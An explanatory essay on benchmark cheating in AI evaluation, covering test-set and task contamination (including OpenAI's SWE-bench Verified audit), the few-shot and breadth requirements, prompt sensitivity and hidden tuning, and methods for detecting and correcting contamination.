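# Few-shot evaluation as a defence against benchmark cheating: requiring few-shot ability and performance across many benchmarks

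## Benchmark cheating and the two requirements proposed against it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, sentences to translate, faulty programs to repair or video games to play. The score is useful mainly as evidence of a wider ability. For example, a system that repairs 80% of the programs in a benchmark can presumably repair many other programs as well.

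Benchmark cheating is anything, deliberate or accidental, that raises a benchmark score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Developers train large language models to predict the next word across a large part of the public internet, which includes many published tests. A developer can therefore train on a test without intending to, or without noticing.

Researchers have proposed two requirements to counter benchmark cheating. The few-shot requirement is that a score counts only if the system got few examples of the task. A system can otherwise become skilled at a task by practising on thousands of examples of it. The breadth requirement is that a system must do well on many different benchmarks, because a trick that works on one should not work on many others.

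### How a score can mislead

Test-set contamination means that test questions or answers were in the training data, so the system can recall an answer instead of working it out. Even the leading developers still struggle with it. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real bug report in one of 12 public software projects. The system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The score became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

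In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. On one problem the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter anyway, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The project's public release notes contain that information.

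OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had 15 turns to vary its approach, and a further model checked that it had not given too much away in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems before, but it doesn't show how many points of the score came from memory, and OpenAI gave no figure. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues, who deliberately trained models on test data, give a better idea of how large the effect can be.

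SWE-bench Verified also contained flawed problems, which pushed scores down. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws. Some tests rejected correct repairs that did not use a particular function name, even though the description never mentioned it. A model that has seen the original repair can supply that name, so contamination helps a good deal on problems that a capable model would fail without it. OpenAI recommended a different set, SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. After a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that set are broken too.

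Task contamination is harder to see. The test questions are new to the model, but its training data included other examples of the same task. This does no harm if the developer claims only that the model can answer questions of this type, but a claim that it picked up the task from five examples would be false. Li and Flanigan later looked for signs of task contamination in language models.

A system can also overfit to a benchmark by fitting features of one test that do not carry over to other tests of the same ability. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, gives an example from inference tests, where a system must judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The makers of such tests paid online workers to write the sentences, and workers who needed a contradiction often inserted the word "not". Language models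 trained on these sentences learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence contained a negation, even though "the man is not sleeping" follows from "the man is awake". The makers had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so both sets contained the same pattern and the shortcut earned a high score.

A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on it. If they try a hundred versions of a system and keep the one that scores best, that version's lead will be partly real and partly due to luck on those particular questions.

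### Prompts, examples and weights

A developer can prepare a finished language model for a task in two quite different ways. Fine-tuning is further training, which changes the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output). In-context learning leaves the weights as they are: the model improves at a task from material in the prompt, the text that it receives before it answers. A prompt for a small word puzzle might look like this:

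```
These words run backwards. Write them forwards.
regit = tiger
nomel = lemon
eldnac =
```

The model continues the text with what it predicts should come next, ideally "candle". This prompt is few-shot because it includes two worked examples. It would be one-shot with a single example and zero-shot with only the instruction.

This usage follows *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues put as many examples into the prompt as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and compared this with fine-tuning, which typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. "Few" could therefore mean dozens of examples, and the number depended as much on the length of GPT-3's prompt as on any theory of learning.

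### The few-shot requirement

In 2020 the usual way to get a high score on a language benchmark was to fine-tune a broadly trained model on the benchmark's own training set. Brown and colleagues objected that collecting a large labelled dataset for every new task is expensive, and hardly possible for many useful tasks, such as criticising a short story. They also argued that people usually need only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples to do a new task.

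Brown and colleagues' remaining objection concerns the scores. The more flexible a model is and the narrower its fine-tuning data, the more it can exploit accidental patterns in those data. A fine-tuned model's benchmark score, even at nominally human level, therefore "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task". The case of "not" shows why limiting the number of examples should help. The link between negation and contradiction is statistical and emerges over thousands of sentences. Ten sentences in a prompt rarely contain enough of a pattern to exploit, so a system that does well after ten must be drawing on something else.

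GPT-3 showed that few-shot scores can be well above guessing, without which a rule of this kind would have had little use. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The 71.2% score matched or beat the best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 still did poorly on some other benchmarks, including some for inference and reading comprehension.

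Brown and colleagues were mostly interested in building more useful models. Linzen, whose paper appeared in the same month, wanted to change evaluation by using benchmarks only for testing. Developers could teach a model the task with a separate dataset but could not fine-tune it on the benchmark, because even careful designers may never manage to keep unintended regularities out of a benchmark. The ranking would favour systems that do well with minimal instruction. Linzen also thought the usual comparison with people was unfair, since a fine-tuned model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from the same source as the test, while the human annotators relied on their general understanding of language.

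The two papers disagree about which data to count. Linzen wanted to limit the broad training as well. By Linzen's estimates, the training text of leading language models had grown from 3.3 billion words in October 2018 (Google's BERT) to about 130 billion a year later (Google's T5), whereas a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. Linzen therefore proposed that all competitors train on the same text of moderate size. Brown and colleagues limited the examples in the prompt but trained GPT-3 on a dataset about a hundred times the size of its predecessor's. A score can be few-shot in their sense even if the training text contained the task many times.

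They were aware of this, and in a footnote they left open whether a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt or merely recognises one it saw in training. The argument for the few-shot requirement depends heavily on the answer. If the examples only trigger a skill the model has already practised extensively, limiting their number does not limit how much practice it has had. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, also requires counting everything the system has had available to learn from.

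GPT-3's training data was contaminated with test items. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove all their benchmarks from it, but a bug left some overlaps in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. They flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. They concluded that either their method flagged too much or contamination had little effect.

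That result is only partly reassuring. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the unflagged items might differ in difficulty from the flagged ones, which could hide an effect of memory. They also found 132 Winograd schemas in the training data, though in a different format from the test. A Winograd schema is a puzzle in which the reader must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Several older benchmarks for predicting text were almost entirely in the training data, so they withheld those results.

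### The breadth requirement

Testing systems on many tasks was already common by then. GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE are suites of language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether a sentence is grammatical. A system's overall score is the average of its scores on all the tasks.

Requiring good performance across many benchmarks can make it harder to cheat with a single trick. If a trick has an even chance of working on any given benchmark, and the benchmarks are unrelated, the chance that it works on all of a set of ten is 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand. A developer who wanted to cheat would need a new trick for nearly every benchmark, and at some point it would be less work to build a system with the ability. This argument depends on the benchmarks being unrelated, but tests written by the same kind of online worker may share the same flaws,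 and tests on the public web may all end up in the same training data.

GLUE had a different weakness, because each of its tasks came with its own training set. Developers fine-tuned their models on these sets before testing, so a model could learn a separate shortcut for each task. T5 averaged 88.9% on SuperGLUE, just below the 89.8% of untrained human annotators and over 20 points above BERT's score a few months earlier. Linzen attributed the gain to scale rather than to any significant new idea. Models that scored very well on tests of this type also made mistakes that people rarely make. For example, after fine-tuning on a large inference dataset, BERT was likely to conclude that if a detective followed a suspect, the suspect followed the detective. The breadth of the suite did not rule out shallow methods, because models could train on thousands of examples per task.

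The fullest early argument for breadth came from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues defined evaluation overfitting as doing well in an evaluation without doing well across the "target distribution", the range of conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. Their example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must get up a steep hill. The best way to drive the car is well known, so a designer can write it into a program, which will then beat every competitor that has to learn.

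Nobody would publish that as a learning algorithm, but milder versions are hard to avoid. Researchers can usually run the simulator without limit. Each time they adjust the learning rate, or the way the program represents its surroundings, they learn a little more about the coming test. Whiteson and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, a self-interested designer who wants the best score even if the agent will not generalise. They did not think most researchers were like this. They wanted a method that would spare honest researchers from worrying about their own unconscious bias.

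The method is to test on many environments at random. In place of one environment, the evaluator defines a "generalized environment"

G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩

where Θ is a set of environments and μ is a probability distribution over them. For each trial the evaluator draws a new environment from Θ according to μ, and the agent's result is a summary of its scores over all the trials. In a helicopter competition of the time, for example, the agent had to hover in place under a wind that changed from trial to trial and that it did not know beforehand. The designer could practise on as many winds as desired, but could not build in the answer to a particular one.

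In this open version the designer knows G and may still tailor the agent to it, which is fine when G matches the target. When G is only a rough guess at the conditions that matter, Whiteson and colleagues recommended a secret version, in which the designer gets a fixed set of environments for practice and a neutral party tests the agent on others. A modern counterpart is the held-out benchmark, which the developer can't train on or tune against. Somebody has to keep the secret, which Whiteson and colleagues thought feasible for a single competition but probably not for comparing systems over many years.

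Whiteson and colleagues also distinguished overfitting from fitting. A program built to fly helicopters is not overfit just because it cannot play chess, but it would be if it could fly only in the winds of the competition. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a system is overfit until someone has specified the range of tasks it is for. That was easy for the helicopter, where the range was one of wind speeds. A system claimed to have general capability, meaning ability that carries over to tasks nobody prepared it for, has no defined set of tasks to sample at random. Evaluators instead assemble a battery, a set of benchmarks used together, largely from existing tests. The guarantee from random sampling does not extend to such a battery, although the general idea still applies.

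### What each requirement should catch

On paper the two requirements cover different kinds of cheating:

| Kind of cheating | Few-shot requirement | Breadth requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set contamination | No: the model has stored the answers before the test begins | Only if some benchmarks in the battery stayed out of the training data |
| Task contamination | Only if the limit applies to the training data as well as the prompt | Partly: the training data would need examples of every task |
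| Shortcuts learned from a benchmark's own training set | Yes: a handful of examples seldom reveals the shortcut | Partly: one shortcut rarely fits many tests, but a model can learn one for each |
| Repeated tuning against the test | No: tuning takes scores and needs no worked examples | Largely, if the same version of the system has to take every test |

SWE-bench Verified shows that limiting examples does not protect against memorised answers. Its problems come with no worked examples, so every score on it met the strictest few-shot rule, yet the models had already seen some of the solutions. GLUE, by contrast, covers a variety of tasks but sets no limit on examples. An evaluator worried about both memorised answers and unlimited examples has reason to require both few-shot ability and performance across many benchmarks.

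### Both requirements in one rule

The forecasting site Metaculus did so in January 2020, with a question that asks people to predict a date: Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). By September 2025 it had attracted 1,675 forecasters, whose median answer was April 2027. "Weakly general" needed a definition that someone could check. In the wording of March 2023, as it appears in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single system has to do all of the following:

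- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, of the type that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a competition for conversational programs;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
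- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The test measures breadth by combining conversation, language puzzles, mathematics and a game. The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. Without this requirement, a developer could pass by bundling four specialised programs that can do nothing outside the four tasks. Any battery of tests, however long, has the same loophole unless its rules define what counts as one system.

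The limits on preparation apply only to the SAT and the game. A developer may train on any number of Winograd schemas, and GPT-3's training data soon turned out to contain more than a hundred of them. The word "robust" is presumably meant to guard against this sort of problem. Some versions of the SAT criterion also omit the limit of ten exams, which leaves a limit on practice only for the game.

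Where the limit does apply, it is stricter than the few-shot rule of Brown and colleagues, because it covers all of the system's training data and not only the prompt. This would deal with task contamination if anyone could enforce it. Other mathematics problems are allowed as long as they are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, but it is unclear whether a book of SAT-style practice questions would count as distinct. Counting the exams is also difficult, because only the developer can search the training data of a model trained on a large part of the web. Under the question's rules, a confident and credible statement from the developer is enough. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

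## Running a few-shot test without hidden tuning

A few-shot test limits the examples in the prompt, but the evaluator still has to decide how many examples to use, which ones, in what order, how to word the prompt, how to read the answer, and what help the system may have. Each of these decisions can change the score. An evaluator who makes them by trying out alternatives on hundreds of labelled questions has used hundreds of examples, even if the final prompt contains only five. Evaluators therefore need to make these decisions before seeing any results.

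### Decisions that change the score

Adding examples to the prompt does not always help. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematical reasoning, solved 83.8% with no examples and at most 74.2% with examples from the benchmark's own training set. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, improved from 67.3% without examples to about 80% with them. Pushkin and colleagues think that examples distract a model that already reasons well by making it imitate an unfamiliar style.

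Their results also depended heavily on how they read the answers. In GSM8K's worked solutions, the final number follows four hash signs. When a simple program searched for those signs, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% with one example. When the researchers instead asked the model for only its final number, it scored 86.9%. With 16 examples, the two methods gave 81.1% and 84.5%. The rise from 3% to 81% under the first method came mostly from the model learning where to put the hash signs, but an evaluator who used only that method could easily conclude that it was learning mathematics from the examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise reports that some strong models gain nothing from worked examples except the expected format.

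Scores also depend on which examples are used and, almost as much, on their order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew ten sets of examples for each task and arranged each set in ten orders. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across sets and 2.0 points across orders of the same set, which can reverse the ranking of two models that are a point or two apart. They tested models of up to 27 billion parameters and a small version of GPT-5, so the largest models may behave differently. An evaluator could search for a good order, but this took about 250 labelled questions, and the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another.

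Even the character that separates the examples can change a model's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For three small models, the scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18 to 29 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with an at sign and 33.0% with a question mark, but it averaged 69.3% across separators, so the question mark was probably an unusually bad choice.

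On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can let the model write its answer or calculate which option the model gives the highest probability. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 openly available models the same 3,679 questions, without worked examples, under 26 combinations of prompt format, option order and scoring method, all in normal use. Google's gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the combination. Four models came first under at least one combination, although two did so only once, by margins of one and three questions. The scoring method affected the results more than the prompt format or option order.

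The evaluator must also decide whether the system may reason at length, use tools or train during the test. In Pushkin and colleagues' experiment, starting the answer with "Let's think step by step" raised Llama 3.1's score from 67.3% to 81.4%. Tools such as a calculator or a search engine add abilities that the model may lack, and they need instructions, which can also be tuned. On *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a benchmark in which models use tools to answer questions about maps and the environment, new instructions raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from 25.8% to 48.4% in a single run. In test-time training, the system updates its weights on the few examples before it answers. This needs no additional labelled examples, but it is a form of fine-tuning, so the score is not evidence of in-context learning.

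### How early few-shot results used many examples

Because results depended so much on the prompt, researchers looked for good ones. Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that this search had used far more data than the prompts contained. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had compared phrasings and numbers of examples by measuring GPT-3's accuracy on validation sets, which are labelled questions set aside for such comparisons. The developers of CLIP, an image classifier that supposedly needed no examples of a task, had tuned its prompts on a training set of 1.28 million labelled images.

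Perez and colleagues called this "tuned few-shot learning" and argued that it is not few-shot learning, because anyone with a large validation set could have trained on it instead. In true few-shot learning, the developer must choose the prompt and every other setting using only the few examples. The researchers tested two standard ways of doing this.

Suppose there are five examples and twelve candidate prompts. In cross-validation, the evaluator puts four of the examples into a prompt and asks the model about the fifth. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so it is low when the model is confident and right. Each example takes a turn as the fifth, and the evaluator averages the losses:

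CV = average over *k* of −log *p*(answer *k* | question *k*, the other four examples)

Minimum description length uses the same loss but adds the examples one at a time. The model answers the first question with no examples, the second after seeing one, and the fifth after seeing four:

MDL = average over *k* of −log *p*(answer *k* | question *k*, the examples before *k*)

The name comes from data compression. If a model gives the correct answers high probability, a computer can use the model to store those answers in fewer bits. With either method, the evaluator picks the prompt with the lowest average. Perez and colleagues also averaged over all 120 possible orders of the five examples, so that the choice would not depend on one lucky order.

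The main test was LAMA, in which a model completes statements of fact, such as where Dante was born. It used 41 kinds of fact, about 12 candidate prompts for each, and nine models ranging from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Prompts chosen by either method scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, recovering only 20–40% of the gap between a random prompt and the best one.

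Shah (2021), in *[AN #152]: How we’ve overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, put the gap between a random prompt and the best one at 5 to 6 points. By that estimate, the two methods gain 1 or 2 points over a random prompt, and typical few-shot scores on this benchmark were 3 to 5 points too high. Perez and colleagues' figures imply a gap of more than 6 points and an inflation of 5 to 7. Some of the gap may be luck, because Perez and colleagues appear to have chosen the best prompt by its score on the test questions.

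The two methods were also unreliable. For most model sizes, the prompt that cross-validation chose beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time, and there was a 27% chance that it would lower the score by about 13 points. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help, and neither did more computation. Other settings were just as hard to choose. ADAPET, a fine-tuned model, led the few-shot ranking on SuperGLUE at the time. It averaged 77.2 with the settings that did best on validation data, 73.0 with settings chosen by cross-validation, and 73.9 with settings picked at random.

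These models are old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but the objection to counting only the examples in the prompt applies to any model.

### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

Choosing among prompts causes a second problem, which would arise even if all the prompts were equally good. Suppose that an evaluator has twelve prompts, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tries each one on its own 100 questions. By chance, some prompts will get easier questions than others. The standard error of each score is

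√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. If the evaluator reports the highest score, it will on average be too high by

σ × *m*<sub>N</sub>,

a formula given in *Decision System Engineering* (2026). Here σ is the standard error, and *m*<sub>N</sub> is the expected maximum of N random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For twelve draws *m*<sub>N</sub> is about 1.63, so the best prompt looks 4.9 × 1.63 ≈ 8 points better than it is. The evaluator reports 68% for a system whose true accuracy is 60%. With a hundred prompts the error would be about 12 points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

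Using 1,000 questions per prompt would reduce the error to about 2.5 points. The error is also smaller if every prompt gets the same questions, as is usual, because an easy set of questions then raises all the scores together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) analyses the same effect for developers who privately test several versions of a model and publish the best. In its statistical model, if every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the error from 8 points to 4.

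Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They used two automatic methods to search for good prompts for 11 openly available models, on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scoring the winning prompt on the same questions used to select it gave results that were 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average. Part of that difference arises because their reference score was for a weighted mixture of the shortlisted prompts, not a single winner. Even so, in 52 of 88 cases with prompts found by random search, relying on the winner's score led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

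Hidden tuning can be unintentional. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and found that most models' published scores were above the median score across plausible prompts. A developer may simply have reported results from the prompt that worked best during development.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains the usual remedy, which is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. In the example above, that would bring the reported score back to about 60%. The result would still not be few-shot, because the evaluator would have used 1,200 labelled questions to choose the prompt.

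### Whether current models still depend on the prompt

Hidden prompt tuning would matter less if newer models did equally well with any reasonable prompt, and on some tests they do. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam, using three different prompts. The models scored about 98% with every prompt, though scores that high have little room to vary.

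Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tried 12 prompt templates on a set of multiple-choice science questions. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 by the probability of each option, its results had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. This fell to 0.5 points when another model judged whether Gemma 2's written answers were correct. Human reviewers largely agreed with that model's judgments.

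This is a strong argument for fixing the scoring first, and it fits Parupudi's findings and the hash-sign case. The prompt still has an effect. When people marked a sample of answers from all six of Hua and colleagues' benchmarks, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. The changes in verdict seem largely to cancel out in the average.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two leading models of 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, without worked examples. In the worst case, typos and similar changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's by 9.3. Rewording lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points, and these figures are more relevant here because evaluators don't normally put typos in their questions. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Across all the models they tested, a single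 change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Current models can therefore still gain or lose several points from the wording alone, though the amount varies widely between models.

### A protocol

Such tests have no settled standard. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide that was open until March 2026, the American standards agency NIST describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The steps below combine Perez and colleagues' recommendations with the later findings.

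1. Before running anything, write down the number of examples, the pool they come from, the wording and separators, the scoring method, and the rules on reasoning, tools and training. Keep the exact prompts from the developer, who could otherwise train on them.
2. Check on questions from a different task that the scoring accepts correct answers in any reasonable format.
3. Use one prompt fixed in advance or, better, average over several. Averaging puts a system that needs a carefully made prompt at a disadvantage. Its developer can report the best prompt separately, along with the number of labelled questions it took to find.
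4. Draw new examples, in a new order, for each run. Five prompts with ten draws each make 50 runs.
5. Count every labelled example that influenced any decision, including settings borrowed from earlier work on the same benchmark. A prompt chosen with 250 questions gives a result based on at least 250 examples.
6. Carry out the planned runs once, and report every prompt considered, the mean score, the standard deviation, and the lowest and highest scores. When comparing two models, also report how often they change places from one run to another.

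## Checking that the task is new to the model

The main weakness of the few-shot requirement is that an evaluator usually can't tell how many examples of the task were in the training data. If a prompt contains five labelled film reviews and the training data contained 10,000, the model has had 10,005 examples, even if the review it must label is newly written.

Task contamination is hard to avoid because developers deliberately train models on questions and answers to make them more useful. Before claiming few-shot learning, an evaluator therefore has to check whether the model has already been trained on the task.

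### Comparing older and newer datasets

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) looked for the effect of prior training on a task by comparing few-shot scores on datasets published before and after a model's developer collected its training data. The model cannot have trained on the later datasets. If its scores came only from the examples in the prompt, it should do about as well on the later datasets as on earlier ones of similar difficulty.

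They tested 12 models: five versions of GPT-3, from the original davinci to GPT-3.5-turbo, and seven open models, including Meta's LLaMA. The 16 classification tasks dated from 2009 to 2023. Nine came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, and the seven newer ones included labelling statements from the US central bank as "hawkish" or "dovish". Of the 192 combinations of model and dataset, 136 used a dataset older than the model's training data, and the other 56 used a newer dataset.

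Li and Flanigan compared each score with the majority baseline, the accuracy of a program that gives every item the most common label. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, that accuracy is 50.9%. The models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. In 51 combinations, the dataset was newer and the model could not produce examples of the task on request. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

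That last result probably understates what the models could do, because some of them seem to have failed to answer in the expected form. On a 2021 dataset about sentiment in the news, the open models Fairseq MoE and GPT-J scored 0.0% and 4.2% without examples, far below random guessing. The results on newer datasets also come disproportionately from older and weaker models, because few datasets appeared after the latest models. Li and Flanigan found the same difference when they compared older and newer datasets within each model, which partly answers this second objection.

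They raised two other doubts themselves. The first was that datasets might have become harder over the years, so they left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked that fine-tuned models did no worse on the newer datasets (release date explained 0.1% of the variation in accuracy). The second was that a newer dataset can also be contaminated. The creators of the central bank dataset had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and OpenAI may have trained later versions on what they typed in.

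GPT-3 might also have improved on the older datasets because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. Li and Flanigan rejected this explanation because davinci-002 did better than davinci-001 on the older datasets but worse on the newer ones. Their detailed results show this pattern only for prompts without examples. With examples, davinci-002 did better on five of the seven newer datasets. The study is still good evidence that many of these models had been trained on the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores.

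### What the checks miss

Comparing dates requires little more than published information, and it should catch most contamination that raises scores. But anything else that changes over time can produce the same pattern, so Li and Flanigan added three more direct checks.

One way to check whether a task is new to a model is to search its training data for examples of the task. Researchers who tried this could do so only for Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA with small public fine-tuning sets, and they had to read the matches by hand. Vicuna's set contained 33 examples of the inference task RTE, on which Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA. Alpaca's set contained eight examples of labelling sentiment, and Alpaca scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on film reviews. This suggests that even a few training examples can matter, although Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on a task for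 which the search found no examples. A search will miss examples in an unexpected format, and outsiders cannot run one on a model whose training data is secret.

An evaluator without the training data can ask the model to write examples of the task from memory. The davinci-001 model could do this for 3 of the 16 tasks and GPT-3.5-turbo for 13. The test only works with models that follow instructions, and even then it can fail. Alpaca produced no film-review examples, although its training data contained some. A capable model could also cause a false alarm by inventing an example after reading only a description of the task.

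The remaining check, membership inference, tests whether a particular item was in the training data. Li and Flanigan used Spider, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a database query, but left the description of the database out of the prompt. A model that wrote the exact query from the dataset, with the right table and column names, had almost certainly been trained on it. Models that produced more exact matches were also more accurate on Spider when given the full prompt, with a correlation of 0.88. (One caption gives 0.88 as R², which would make the correlation about 0.94.) This does not prove that memorization caused the accuracy, because stronger models may be better at both reproducing queries and writing them. The check is also unsuitable for classification, because a model may have been trained on an item without its label, and it can easily guess the label.

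Newer forms of membership inference use the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of an item. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested four of these methods on a model that had been trained on certain test items a known number of times. They measured how often each method could distinguish an item in the training data from one that was not, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The methods were right 52–56% of the time for items that appeared once in the training data, and at least 98% of the time for items that appeared 64 times or more.

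Finding nothing in these checks is only weak evidence that the task is new. It is safest to use a dataset created after the developer collected the training data, but a new dataset can still contain an old task. For example, an evaluator would learn little about few-shot learning from film reviews published tomorrow, because classifying film reviews is an old task.

### Reworded test questions

Developers who want to keep test questions out of the training data often search for shared runs of words, as Brown and colleagues did for GPT-3. Such searches are easy to evade. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword test questions until a search of this kind no longer flagged them. In one GSM8K problem, for example, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each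 day". They then trained fairly small models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals:

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Even training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised Llama 2's score on the English version to 80.9%. On MMLU and GSM8K, the original models had five examples in the prompt and the contaminated models had none, so the contaminated models met a stricter few-shot requirement.

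Reworded test questions can get into training data by accident when developers train on text written by other models. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems in CodeAlpaca, a public training set generated by GPT-3.5. They proposed searching for the training items closest in meaning to each test question, then asking a strong language model whether any is a rewording of it.

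Some developers now do something similar. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. Even a perfect search of this kind finds only versions of the test questions. It doesn't protect against task contamination, because thousands of other problems of the same type can stay in the training data.

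An evaluator without the training data can reword the test instead. C-BOD, a method from 2025, compares a model's scores on the original and reworded questions. A model that relies on the original wording should lose points. The result is hard to interpret because a model can also lose points on wording it has never handled well, and a model trained on several rewordings of each question might lose none.

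### Planting questions in the training data

Developers, unlike outsiders, can plant test items in the training data. Wei and colleagues suggest that they add some randomly chosen items a known number of times and keep others out. The developer can then compare the model's behaviour on items it was certainly trained on with its behaviour on items it was not. About ten planted items are enough to turn the output of a simple membership check into a usable probability that the model was trained on any given item.

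The developer can use these probabilities to correct the score. Wei and colleagues tested several formulas, of which this one did best under many conditions:

corrected score = average over all items of [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *y*]

Here *y* is 1 if the model answered the item correctly and 0 otherwise, *p* is the probability that the item was in the training data, and *c* is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it. For example, a correctly answered item with *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.4 counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer instead of a full one.

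Dropping the suspicious items would be easier, but it gives the wrong score if the leaked items were unusually hard or easy. However, estimating *c* takes far more data than estimating *p*, and *p* is unreliable for items that the model has seen only once. The correction also doesn't address task contamination. If seeing some test items makes a model better at others, Wei and colleagues treat the improvement as genuine generalisation, which is reasonable unless the aim is to show few-shot learning.

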